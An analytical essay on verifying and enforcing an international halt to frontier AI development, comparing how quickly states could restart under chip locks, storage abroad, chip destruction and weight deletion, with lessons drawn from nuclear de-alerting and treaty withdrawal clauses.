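Scher and colleagues also suggest a milder version, which connects the chips with slow cables so that they can run models but not train them. Suppose each server must exchange a terabyte of updates after every training step, over a link of 25 gigabits (about 3.1 gigabytes) a second. Each exchange takes 320 seconds, so a run of 100,000 steps would spend about a year on exchanges alone. If engineers found a way to exchange updates only every 100 steps, the total would fall to less than four days. Slow cables therefore work only while training methods stay much the same, which is one reason the MIRI draft would restrict research into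 training across scattered machines.

The draft would also gather chips at inspected sites. Within 120 days, every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips would have to be at a declared site, and owners would have to give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Large data centres could stay where they are, under the same owners. Gathering the chips adds no time to a restart, because a government can expel the inspectors from a site on its own soil and switch the machines on. But it leaves other countries with fewer places to watch and, if necessary, disable. Expelling the inspectors would also alert those countries the same day.

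Engineers could go further and design chips that lock unless a rival country keeps sending them a code. If the rival stopped sending codes, a cheater could continue only until its last one expired, which would take up to a month with 30-day codes and at most a day with one-day codes. But with one-day codes, a connection fault lasting a day would also shut down the chips that hospitals and banks relied on.

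The owner has to replace its chips if the lock holds, but the lock adds no time if the owner has secretly found a way around it, and the rival may not find out until too late. Inspectors could test for this by withholding codes from randomly chosen machines and checking that they stop. Scher and colleagues, using another group's 2024 estimates, expect locks that can withstand a state to take two to five years to develop. They think engineers could then fit them to existing chips in one to two years, so a halt that began today would have to start with physical measures.

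Who controls the lock also matters. The MIRI draft would let an executive council disable chips remotely if it could not verify compliance. But the council would at first include only the United States and China and would need consensus to act, so either could block an order against itself. If each country instead holds the codes for the other's chips, neither needs the other's agreement to stop a violation. The honest side could not respond as it does in Gan's model, though, because it would need the cheater's codes to restart its own locked chips. That would be dangerous if the cheater were using hidden chips without locks.

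Storing the chips abroad avoids relying on a technical lock. A cooperative host could return them in time for full service to resume in 5 to 15 weeks. If the host refused, the owner would have to buy new chips or take the old ones by force, which would be obvious to everyone. A rival host might use the chips itself, so a neutral country would be safer, preferably one that stores them in a warehouse without enough electricity to run them.

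### How long would replacement hardware take?

An owner that has permanently lost its chips needs new ones and a data centre to run them in. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* cites Epoch AI figures of at least four months to build a new data centre, or 12 months for one at gigawatt scale. If the old building is still standing, the owner can avoid most of the construction time, and the delay depends more on how long it takes to get new chips.

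That wait depends on how much factory capacity the owner controls. If the world's stock of chips doubles every *D* months, the factories are working fast enough to replace the whole stock in

*D* ÷ ln 2 ≈ 1.44 × *D* months

This is 8.7 months if the doubling time is six months, as in Gan's scenario, and 17 months if it is a year. A single cheater needs far fewer chips. If today's stock of about 20 million advanced AI chips doubles every year, factories are making about 14 million a year, or 100,000 in less than three days. A state with 1 percent of that output would need eight to nine months to make 100,000.

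These figures assume that the factories are already running. They might stand idle during a halt, and restarting them could add four to six months, because making and packaging an advanced chip takes months even on a working line. Destroying every chip but leaving the factories intact might therefore delay a major producer by only about half a year.

Replacing the factories takes much longer. A state that can still buy the machines and hire people who know how to use them would need three to five years, at a reasonable guess. If the suppliers have gone too, it has to recreate a highly specialised industry. Scher and colleagues note that one Dutch company, ASML, makes all the lithography machines that print the most advanced chips, and that two or three plants probably make most AI chips. They estimate that a country would need "a decade or more" to build the necessary infrastructure if the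 world decommissioned both the existing chips and the supply chain. Their estimate is a judgement rather than a calculation, but it is plausible given how few companies have mastered each step.

Ordinary computers are a poor substitute for AI chips. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, another Astral Codex Ten post, cites an estimate that training one frontier model would take 5 to 10 percent of all the phones and computers in the world. A government might conceivably enlist that many devices, but not in secret. The largest successful training run on scattered machines has reached about 0.1 percent of frontier scale, and it used AI chips.

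Some countries would also rebuild faster than others, so destroying the same share of each side's chips would not leave them equal. The Carnegie Endowment, a think tank in Washington, found that American data centre projects move faster than those in most other countries, although limits on the power grid, permits and local opposition are shrinking that lead. China might therefore refuse to destroy its chips unless the agreement also limited how fast each side could rebuild.

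The table shows how long the owner would need to regain the use of 100,000 chips under each measure. The times for locks and destruction are rough estimates.

| Measure | Time to regain use | Would others notice? |
|---|---|---|
| Seals and cameras | 3 days to 2 weeks | Within minutes, if the cameras are live |
| Network links removed | 3 weeks to 3 months; 1–3 days for one copy of the model | Within a day for the full service; perhaps not for one server |
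| Chips gathered at inspected sites at home | 3 days to 2 weeks | The same day, when inspectors lose access |
| Chips that need a rival's code | Days if the lock fails; 4 months to over a year if it holds | At once if the owner defies a refusal; perhaps never if it bypasses the lock in secret |
| Chips stored abroad | 5–15 weeks if the host agrees; otherwise as long as replacement | At once |
| Chips destroyed, factories kept | 4 months to over a year | Within weeks, if inspectors watch the factories |
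| Chips and factories destroyed | 3–5 years; a decade or more without suppliers | Years before the work is finished |

### Monitor the chips or destroy them?

Scher and colleagues at MIRI decided against destroying the chips, although MIRI wants to prevent superintelligence for decades if necessary. They accept that destruction would lengthen breakout time, because a violator would have to rebuild an industry where others could see it, but they do not think the extra time clearly justifies losing all AI chips.

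Their main reason is that people can keep using existing AI models safely if inspectors can tell what the chips are doing. They think this is feasible, at least while so few companies make the chips. Letting countries keep and use chips under supervision would also give them a reason to join the agreement. Destroying the chips would be expensive too. At the 2025 price Scher and colleagues give, about $500,000 for 16 H100s, replacing the world's 20 million advanced chips would cost roughly $600 billion.

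One argument for destroying chips instead of monitoring them is that a government can expel its inspectors and keep the chips. Monitoring therefore protects other governments only if they respond quickly, which they failed to do in the North Korean and Iranian cases. Scher and colleagues rely on strong verification and the political will to enforce the agreement, and that will may not last for decades.

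Monitoring may also become harder. Scher and colleagues say that inspectors can detect the training of a new model much more easily than they can tell whether an existing one is doing dangerous research. In August 2025 they did not think existing models could speed up AI development much, but models have improved greatly since then. Under their draft, if inspectors cannot be sure what the chips are doing, the owner has to switch them off and let inspectors keep checking that they stay off. But chips that are off provide no services, which was the main reason for keeping them, so the only reasons left are their resale value and the option of ending the halt quickly.

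Destroying the hardware would add less time if research continued. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold each year. Over ten years, it would fall by a factor of 3^10, or about 59,000. A model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would then take about 1.7 × 10^21, which 16 H100s could perform in little more than a day. A violator might therefore no longer need a chip industry by the time it had rebuilt one. A ban on chips can secure a decade of delay only if research into better methods slows a great deal, which is why the MIRI draft also restricts research.

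There are options between the two. The draft would allow a cap on yearly chip production, so that owners could replace worn-out chips but not stockpile them for a breakout. The AI Futures Project has considered a version of its plan that limits computing capacity instead of algorithms, and *Additional research for Plan A* says this would be easier to enforce.

If a halt covers only training, MIRI's choice is reasonable because the chips still do useful work. If it covers everything, the case for destroying the chips is much stronger, especially if the parties expect the halt to last many years.

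### Data centres within a rival's reach

The AI Futures Project's Plan A would let the world's computing capacity grow under inspection and arrange in advance for its destruction. The project calls the plan a recommendation, not a prediction. The United States and China would move their known chips into data centres that both countries could audit (Astral Codex Ten calls these "whitesites"). New chips would go there too. The monitoring equipment would take one to two years to develop.

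Most new American data centres would be in Mongolia, next to China, and most new Chinese ones would be in Canada, next to the United States. Each country's chips would also need codes from the other country. If the agreement collapsed, each country would stop sending codes and move to seize the other's data centres, which the planners call *mutually assured compute destruction*.

Daniel Kokotajlo, whose team wrote the plan, explains the reasoning in the 80,000 Hours podcast *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, recorded in July 2026. Codes would let a country disable chips without bloodshed, but politicians might fear that someone could hack the codes. Placing the data centres abroad is crude but harder to cheat. He expects that if Chinese troops advanced on an American site in Mongolia, the staff would destroy the chips to stop China from taking them. That would be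 less likely to start a world war than missile strikes on data centres in Virginia. Canada and Mongolia would have to agree, but he thinks other countries would volunteer, because hosting would bring them money and influence.

The aim is to remove the compute overhang and return both countries to roughly where they were before the agreement, although researchers will keep what they have learned in the meantime.

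Each side would also keep a reserve in *cold storage*, out of the other's reach. According to Forethought, the reserves would match the balance before the agreement, with 80 percent for the United States, 8 percent for China and 12 percent for everyone else. The reserve partly solves the problem that locks create, because an honest country could restart some chips without its rival's permission.

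### Would the destruction happen in time?

Forethought doubts that this threat would work, because detecting a violation might take days. With so much extra computing capacity, a cheater might finish an intelligence explosion before anyone acted, or at least copy its weights and new methods somewhere safe before losing its data centres. The cheater could also use millions of AI agents to look for flaws in the monitoring.

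Under the plan Kokotajlo describes, research data centres would publish logs of their work in real time, so rival companies and governments could spot anything suspicious. Monthly audits, by contrast, would leave a cheater a month to work undisturbed. Astral Codex Ten adds that guards would search people for drives and that connections out of the data centres would be so slow that stealing the weights over the network would take decades.

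A connection slow enough that a one-terabyte model would take 20 years to send carries only about 1.6 kilobytes, or 400 tokens of ordinary text, per second. That might be enough for a research site, but it is far too little for a data centre that serves the public. The problem is smaller in a complete halt. Nothing should be running, so inspectors can cut the network altogether, and a rise in power use is enough reason to raise the alarm.

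Even after a prompt alarm, destroying the data centres could be slow. Forethought suggests that a cheater could disable the remote locks beforehand, disrupt its rival's forces and fly in troops to defend its data centres. It proposes keeping the owner's armed forces away from the host country. That might work between two powers but is harder with three. If Europe also caught up, some of its data centres would have to be within China's reach, and the United States would depend on China to destroy them. China and Europe could then cheat together. Kokotajlo accepts that negotiations over who may destroy whose chips could fail.

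Forethought worries most that leaders would not give the order. Fear of retaliation deters countries from launching a nuclear attack, but here it would deter a country from punishing a cheater, because destroying the cheater's data centres would mean losing its own. The country would also have to destroy the cheater's chip factories and robots, or the cheater could soon rebuild. By the late 2030s, that might mean destroying most of both countries' physical economies. China would have another reason to hold back, because falling back on the reserves would cut its computing capacity from more than half of America's to a tenth of America's.

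Kokotajlo agrees that the losses would be huge and says they should be. If destruction did little harm, countries would threaten it over tariffs, but with losses this large they would use it only to stop something worse, such as a rival about to take control of the world. Kokotajlo also concedes that leaders might let a violation pass if they thought the rival's superintelligence would probably be safe. The danger would then be modest by their own estimate, and the world would still have gained several years to prepare.

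This reply is sound only if the leaders have judged the danger correctly, and Kokotajlo's greatest worry about the whole plan is that regulators will judge badly. Forethought's alternative remedy is to let highly reliable AI systems bomb the data centres without human approval. That would make the threat more believable but much more dangerous. If the chance of a false alarm were 1 percent each year, the chance of wrecking both economies by mistake within ten years would be about 10 percent.

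A critic of the AI Futures Project's plan, writing on a web forum, argues that no instrument can detect the start of an AI takeoff the way radar detects a missile launch, so governments would have to rely on experts who disagree. The critic also fears that a country could trigger the destruction for unrelated reasons. If China's economy came to depend less on AI chips than America's, for example, China might gain by destroying both sides' chips. Kokotajlo's argument that the loss would deter misuse is weaker in that case, because the loss would fall mainly on the other side. When the critic complained that the plan lacks rules for settling disputes, one of its creators replied that they would welcome a better structure but think even a loose arrangement would improve on the present situation.

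These objections are weaker against a complete halt with a fixed stock of chips. New data centres would not be speeding up an intelligence explosion, and the economy would already be managing without the idle chips. A leader would find it much easier to order the destruction of machines nobody was using.

### Chips without weights, and weights without chips

An owner that keeps its weights but loses its chips cannot restore a large service or train a successor until it finds new hardware. An owner that deletes its weights but keeps its chips can retrain a model in about ten weeks. The table assumes the same 100,000 chips and no hidden chips or hidden copies of the weights beyond those stated.

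| What the owner keeps | First copy running | Large service running |
|---|---|---|
| Weights and chips | Minutes to 2 days | Hours to 2 weeks |
| Chips only | About 10 weeks | About 10 weeks |
| Weights and one spare server | Minutes to days | 4 months to over a year if factories survive; otherwise years |
| Neither weights nor chips, but factories | 6 months to over a year | 6 months to over a year |

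Removing chips is also easier to verify than deleting weights. Inspectors can count chips, trace them from the factory and check that they have been shredded, but they cannot prove that nobody has kept a copy of the weights. If negotiators have to choose between the two, removing the hardware generally adds more time and gives both sides more reason to believe they have that time.

Deleting the weights would still help limit small-scale use. The MIRI draft would leave clusters of up to 16 H100s outside inspected sites, partly because inspectors would struggle to find anything so small. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory, enough to run the one-terabyte model in the earlier examples. A hacking team that had kept the weights could therefore run a frontier model on a cluster that needed no monitoring. Training one from scratch on the same cluster would be impractical, since Scher and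 colleagues calculate that even 10^24 operations would take two years. If the team had deleted its weights, it could run only published models.

### How hidden chips limit the delay

Hidden chips weaken both measures. The AI Futures Project's median estimate is that China could hide half a percent of advanced AI chips, which would be about 100,000 of today's 20 million. A state with that many could run its stored weights almost at once. If it had deleted the weights, it could retrain a model in about ten weeks, like the owner in the example.

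Hidden chips also limit how much time control of the declared ones can add. By the earlier estimates, a secret project would need between 21 months and five and a half years to close a six-month lag. If inspectors destroyed every declared chip and factory, a state without hidden chips might need a decade to rebuild, but a state with them could still break out in the shorter time. Once control of the declared chips already imposes a delay of a few years, finding another hidden data centre would add more time than tightening that control.

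Destroying the declared chips would also make hidden ones more valuable, because the honest side would have fewer left to respond with. Suppose Plan A's reserves were a tenth of all the chips that existed before the agreement. The United States would have 8 percent of the original stock and China 0.8 percent, a ratio of ten to one. If China had hidden another 0.5 percent, the ratio would fall to about six to one. With reserves equal to the whole original stock, the same hidden chips would barely change the ratio, but both sides could restart at full scale. With no reserves, China's hidden chips would be the only large stock of AI chips in the world.

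## Does an easy restart make a halt more or less stable?

An easy restart makes a halt more stable if the first party to restart gains only a few days' lead, and less stable if it gains a lasting one. Signing is less risky for each party if it knows it could respond quickly to cheating. But its rival could restart just as quickly, so in a crisis each may restart because it fears the other is about to.

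### Why governments want a quick way back

A government that signs a halt risks being cheated or finding that it cannot manage without AI. Both risks are smaller if it can restore its models within days. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke expects governments to prefer an agreement they can leave, because their view of AI's dangers and benefits may change quickly. If they can't leave lawfully, they are more likely to cheat.

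A quick restart also lets a government wait for better evidence. A government that can restart in two days has time to investigate a suspicious signal first, while one that needs ten weeks to retrain a deleted model has to start on the first suspicion or accept being ten weeks late. Keith Payne, a former Pentagon official, made the same case for nuclear missiles that are ready to fire, telling Congress in 2012 that such a missile gives the president "the most time to consider options because it is prompt".

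The ability to restart quickly deters cheating only if the rival believes the honest side would use it. In Gan's model, the rival doesn't believe this when the honest side fears a race more than it fears losing.

### The dispute over nuclear alert

Nuclear strategists have argued about a similar problem since the 1990s. Blair, Feiveson and von Hippel estimated in *Taking Nuclear Weapons off Hair-Trigger Alert* (1997) that the United States and Russia could fire more than 5,000 warheads at each other within half an hour. Both were ready to launch on warning, before an enemy's missiles landed. In January 1995 Russian radar crews spotted a rocket rising off Norway that they could not identify. It was an American probe sent to study the northern lights, but President Yeltsin conferred with advisers while holding the case used to order a nuclear launch. After about eight minutes, officers established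 that the rocket was heading out to sea.

Blair and colleagues wanted both countries to *de-alert* their missiles, meaning to make physical changes that lengthen the time needed to launch them. Engineers could pin open the ignition switches in missile silos, so crews would have to visit each silo before a launch. Removing the warheads would take weeks to reverse. A halted AI model with its weights in storage resembles a de-alerted missile, because it is out of use but its owner can restore it.

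The main objection to de-alerting nuclear weapons is that a crisis would start a race to put them back on alert. Bailey and Barish (1998), writing at Lawrence Livermore, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, argued in *De-Alerting of U.S. Nuclear Forces* that each country would try to restore its weapons faster than the other. In a crisis both might cut corners on safety, and neither would know whether the other intended to go to war. An attacker would also have a reason to strike before its opponent had finished restoring its own weapons to alert.

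Supporters of de-alerting reply that striking first gains nothing if enough of the other side's weapons survive, and they usually cite submarines at sea. Under the 1997 proposal, the United States would still have had up to 576 warheads on six submarines that an enemy could not find, although their crews would have needed at least a day to prepare a launch.

Blair, Esin and colleagues (2010), in *Smaller and Safer*, tested this reply by simulating nuclear wars at least 100 times under each set of assumptions. They divided each country's de-alerted weapons into a first group that could be ready within hours and a second that needed weeks to months. The technical version, Blair, Esin and colleagues' *One Hundred Nuclear Wars* (2011), puts the second group at days to weeks. In the simulations, an attacker that secretly prepared its first group and struck used more warheads than it destroyed.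 It still faced retaliation against more than 100 cities, even when each country had only 500 warheads.

A simpler example comes from UNIDIR's *Reducing Alert Rates of Nuclear Weapons*, a study for the UN's disarmament research institute. Two countries have ten missiles each, and every missile carries ten warheads. If an attacker has a 95 percent chance of destroying each enemy missile, its chance of destroying all ten is

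0.95^10 ≈ 0.60

This leaves a 40 percent chance that at least one missile survives, with enough warheads to hit ten cities.

UNIDIR also points out that the race could already happen, because the United States and Russia both plan to send more submarines to sea and load more weapons in a crisis. The American record is also inconsistent. General Colin Powell warned that putting nuclear weapons back on ships during a crisis could send an exaggerated signal, but two years later he ordered their removal from the surface fleet. That removal is weak evidence that a complete stand-down would be safe, because thousands of other American weapons stayed ready to fire.

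### Do the nuclear replies apply to AI?

The reply about surviving weapons is the strongest in the nuclear debate, because a country with one surviving missile can still do unbearable damage, however many missiles its enemy has. The reply is much weaker for AI, since a country with one surviving data centre can run its models but may still lose a race against a rival with 20.

The replies about timing and visibility apply better. Karas (2001), *De-alerting and De-activating Strategic Nuclear Weapons*, written at Sandia, another American weapons laboratory, sets out tests for a de-alerting measure. Two of them are that both sides should need about the same time to reverse the measure and that each should be able to see the other reversing it. Karas compares de-alerting to two gunslingers leaving their guns with the barkeeper. They can still fetch the guns and fight, but they have time to reconsider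 on the way. Karas found no measure that convincingly passed all the tests, which also covered cost, the survival of weapons and the effect on arms control talks.

An AI restart that everyone can see rules out surprise, but it may also alarm a rival into restarting. Nuclear de-alerting raised the same problem. In 1999 the Pentagon told Congress that it could not verify many de-alerting measures. It could verify the removal of warheads, but it thought that putting them back during a crisis could set off a dangerous chain of events.

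Bailey and Barish objected that inspectors could watch a store of removed warheads but never be sure that a country had no duplicates. Model weights are far easier to duplicate, so restart times that are equal on paper could differ in practice if a country has hidden copies.

### Arsenals kept in parts

Some strategists have proposed that countries keep no usable nuclear weapons, only the ability to rebuild them. According to *Nuclear Weapons Reconstitution and its Discontents* (Ford, 2010), Jonathan Schell's 1984 book *The Abolition* brought this idea into modern disarmament debates. The political scientist Michael Mazarr proposed *virtual nuclear arsenals*, in which countries would keep their weapons in parts. Each would know that if it assembled a bomb, its rivals could do the same. A halt with stored weights and idle chips relies on the same threat, that if one country restarts, its rivals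 can too.

In 1997 Mazarr edited a book on the proposal that included a chapter by the political scientist Kenneth Waltz, *Thoughts About Virtual Nuclear Arsenals*. Waltz opposed abolishing nuclear weapons completely. In *Is Nuclear Zero the Best Option?*, published in The National Interest, he argued that sensible leaders would cheat on a ban because others might, and that a country that feared for its existence would start "a mad scramble to rearm".

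Ford raises a different worry in New Paradigms Forum's *Nuclear Deterrence with Unusable Weapons?*, suggesting that countries would stop competing to build better weapons and instead compete to rebuild them faster. AI companies could easily do the same during a halt, because most preparations for a faster restart would look like ordinary maintenance.

### A crisis between two equal states

A small example with invented numbers shows when fear alone can end a halt. States A and B are equally strong and have both halted. In a crisis, each must choose whether to wait or restart. The halt is worth 10 points to each, and a race is worth 4. If only one restarts, the other follows as soon as it finds out, but the first gains *a* points from its head start and the other loses the same number. The table gives A's points first.

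| | B waits | B restarts |
|---|---|---|
| A waits | 10, 10 | 4 − *a*, 4 + *a* |
| A restarts | 4 + *a*, 4 − *a* | 4, 4 |

Suppose A thinks there is a probability *p* that B is about to restart. On average, waiting instead of restarting gains A

(1 − *p*)(6 − *a*) − *pa* = 6 − *a* − 6*p*

points, so A should wait only if *p* is below 1 − *a*/6.

| What restarting first gains | Value of *a* | A restarts if it thinks the chance that B will restart is above |
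|---|---|---|
| A few days that B soon makes up | 0.3 | 95% |
| A lead that lasts for months | 3 | 50% |
| A nearly decisive lead | 5.4 | 10% |
| A decisive lead | 6 or more | 0%, so A never waits |

Suppose A's monitoring raises an alarm in 90 percent of weeks when B is restarting and in 5 percent of weeks when it is not. In quiet times A puts the chance of a restart at 1 percent, and an alarm raises it to 15 percent. In a crisis A starts from 10 percent, and the same alarm raises it to 67 percent. A still waits if restarting first gains only a few days, but it restarts if it would gain a lead of months, so a false alarm can end the halt. Karas likewise thought a false warning was most likely to start an accidental nuclear war during an international crisis.

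A few days' start could become a lasting lead, depending on what the first state can do with it. At the pace of research before the halt, a three-day start yields three days of progress. If a growing stock of chips has made research 25 times as fast, it yields about two and a half months of progress at the old pace. The first state might also use its model to break into its rival's data centres and stop them from restarting, which would be the closest equivalent of a nuclear first strike. Keeping the stock of chips fixed and the idle machines off the network would make both a lasting lead and such an attack less likely.

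### When one side can restart faster

The length of the head start can be calculated as

head start = detection delay + rival's restart time − own restart time

If both sides take equally long to restart, the first mover's head start equals the detection delay. Two states that each need two days therefore have no more incentive to restart first than two that each need three weeks. But the slower pair has more time to talk. If detection takes two days, a three-week restart leaves 19 days in which both governments know about the violation and neither has a model running.

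Unequal restart times change this. Suppose A needs one week to restart and B needs nine, and each takes a week to detect the other's restart.

| Who restarts first | A is running after | B is running after | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 week | 10 weeks | 9 weeks |
| Both at once | 1 week | 9 weeks | 8 weeks |
| B | 2 weeks | 9 weeks | 7 weeks |

A is ahead whichever side restarts first. If each week of lead is worth half a point, A should restart once it thinks there is a 75 percent chance that B will. If A and B needed the same amount of time, A would wait until the chance reached 92 percent. If each week is worth a full point, a race gives A 12 points, more than the halt does, so A would restart even if it were certain that B would wait.

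B, meanwhile, cannot get ahead by restarting openly, but it can refuse to sign, or prepare in secret by hiding chips or keeping a copy of weights it had promised to delete. A large gap in restart times could therefore tempt the faster side to restart early and the slower side to cheat.

### How likely is a breakdown?

Members of the AI Futures Project have estimated the risks for a ten-year slowdown. One sees about a 50 percent chance that an international agreement breaks down or weakens significantly. Another sees around a 20 percent chance that a secret project overtakes Plan A or comes close enough to force the other parties to act. These are personal judgements. In its scenario, the AI Futures Project gives a secret effort a chance of less than 10 percent. The 20 percent estimate may be higher partly because it includes near misses.

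If the risks were the same every year, the halt would have about a 7 percent chance of breaking down each year and a 19 percent chance over three years. The chance of a secret project over three years would be about 6 percent. A short halt is therefore much safer than a long one from both breakdown and secret projects, but it leaves less time for safety research.

The source of the 20 percent estimate considers an open breakdown a greater danger than a secret project, because a secret project would lead to only slightly worse results and is less likely. The same source concludes that Plan A is better than shutting down all AI, though that conclusion depends partly on how much safety research each plan would allow. If an open breakdown is the greater danger, negotiators should put as much effort into planning an orderly restart as into catching cheaters.

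### Equal and visible restarts

Negotiators could start by matching the two sides' restart times, which is easier to do by slowing the faster side. For example, inspectors could remove more of its network equipment until both sides needed about six weeks to restore full service. Inspectors would have to recheck both times regularly, because either side could learn to restart faster by practising. The agreement could allow each side the same number of announced test restarts with inspectors present, which would keep staff in practice without alarming the rival.

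The slow steps in a restart, such as reconnecting the network, should also be visible. Blair and colleagues proposed electronic seals that could report by encrypted satellite link whether anyone had put a removed part back in a missile. Similar seals on network switches would help detect a restart at a large data centre, but they wouldn't reveal a single hidden server.

### A return in stages

A planned restart could also happen in stages. Finke recommends a first phase of five years, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions under which AI development could safely continue. The parties would then have to accept those conditions. If they could not agree, they could extend the halt by two years or end it. Once a condition was met, the limit on training would rise by one step, and further steps would follow.

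Scher and colleagues plan for stages at the start of their agreement and also suggest conditions for ending it, including a scientific consensus that methods for controlling superintelligence work and strong safeguards against misuse. Such conditions address the danger directly but are much harder to verify than a date. A state that wanted to resume could claim they had been met, and a state that was behind could keep denying it.

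A staged restart restrains a party that has decided to leave the agreement only if the stages are physical. Suppose a neutral country holds 100,000 chips for each side and returns them in ten equal batches, always to both sides at once. A state that breaks the agreement after the first batch has only 10,000 chips. It would do research at a fifth of its full speed, by the earlier rule that ten times the compute makes research five times as fast. Its rival would have the same number of chips, so neither would gain much by moving first.

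### Notice of withdrawal

Finke recommends letting a party withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. Finke's concern is a country outside the agreement that was far behind but has obtained enough chips for the largest training run the agreement allows, and has begun to build a data centre. The members need to be free to resume before it catches up. The fastest known construction of a frontier data centre took about four months, so a longer notice period could hold them back for too long. If every country that could develop advanced AI had joined, Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause.

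Members also need a minimum notice period to protect them from each other. It should last at least as long as the slowest member needs to restart, or a faster one could leave lawfully and gain a head start. Four months is enough if both sides have their weights and chips at home, even if inspectors have removed the network. It is barely enough if the chips are abroad, since returning them and restoring full service could take 15 weeks. It is too short for a member that has deleted its data and software along with its weights and needs six months to rebuild.

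Earlier treaties had very different notice periods for withdrawal. The 1991 START treaty required six months, its successor New START three months, and the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty, which limited warships, two years. The reasons a government must give for leaving can also cause disputes. In 1993 North Korea gave notice that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it changed its mind before the notice period ended. It then withdrew in 2003, and many members still do not recognise that withdrawal.

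During the notice period, the machines should stay off and the inspectors should stay in place. Otherwise, the departing state could use those months to get ahead. However, a clause cannot force the state to wait, just as the IAEA's seals did not stop North Korea in 2002.
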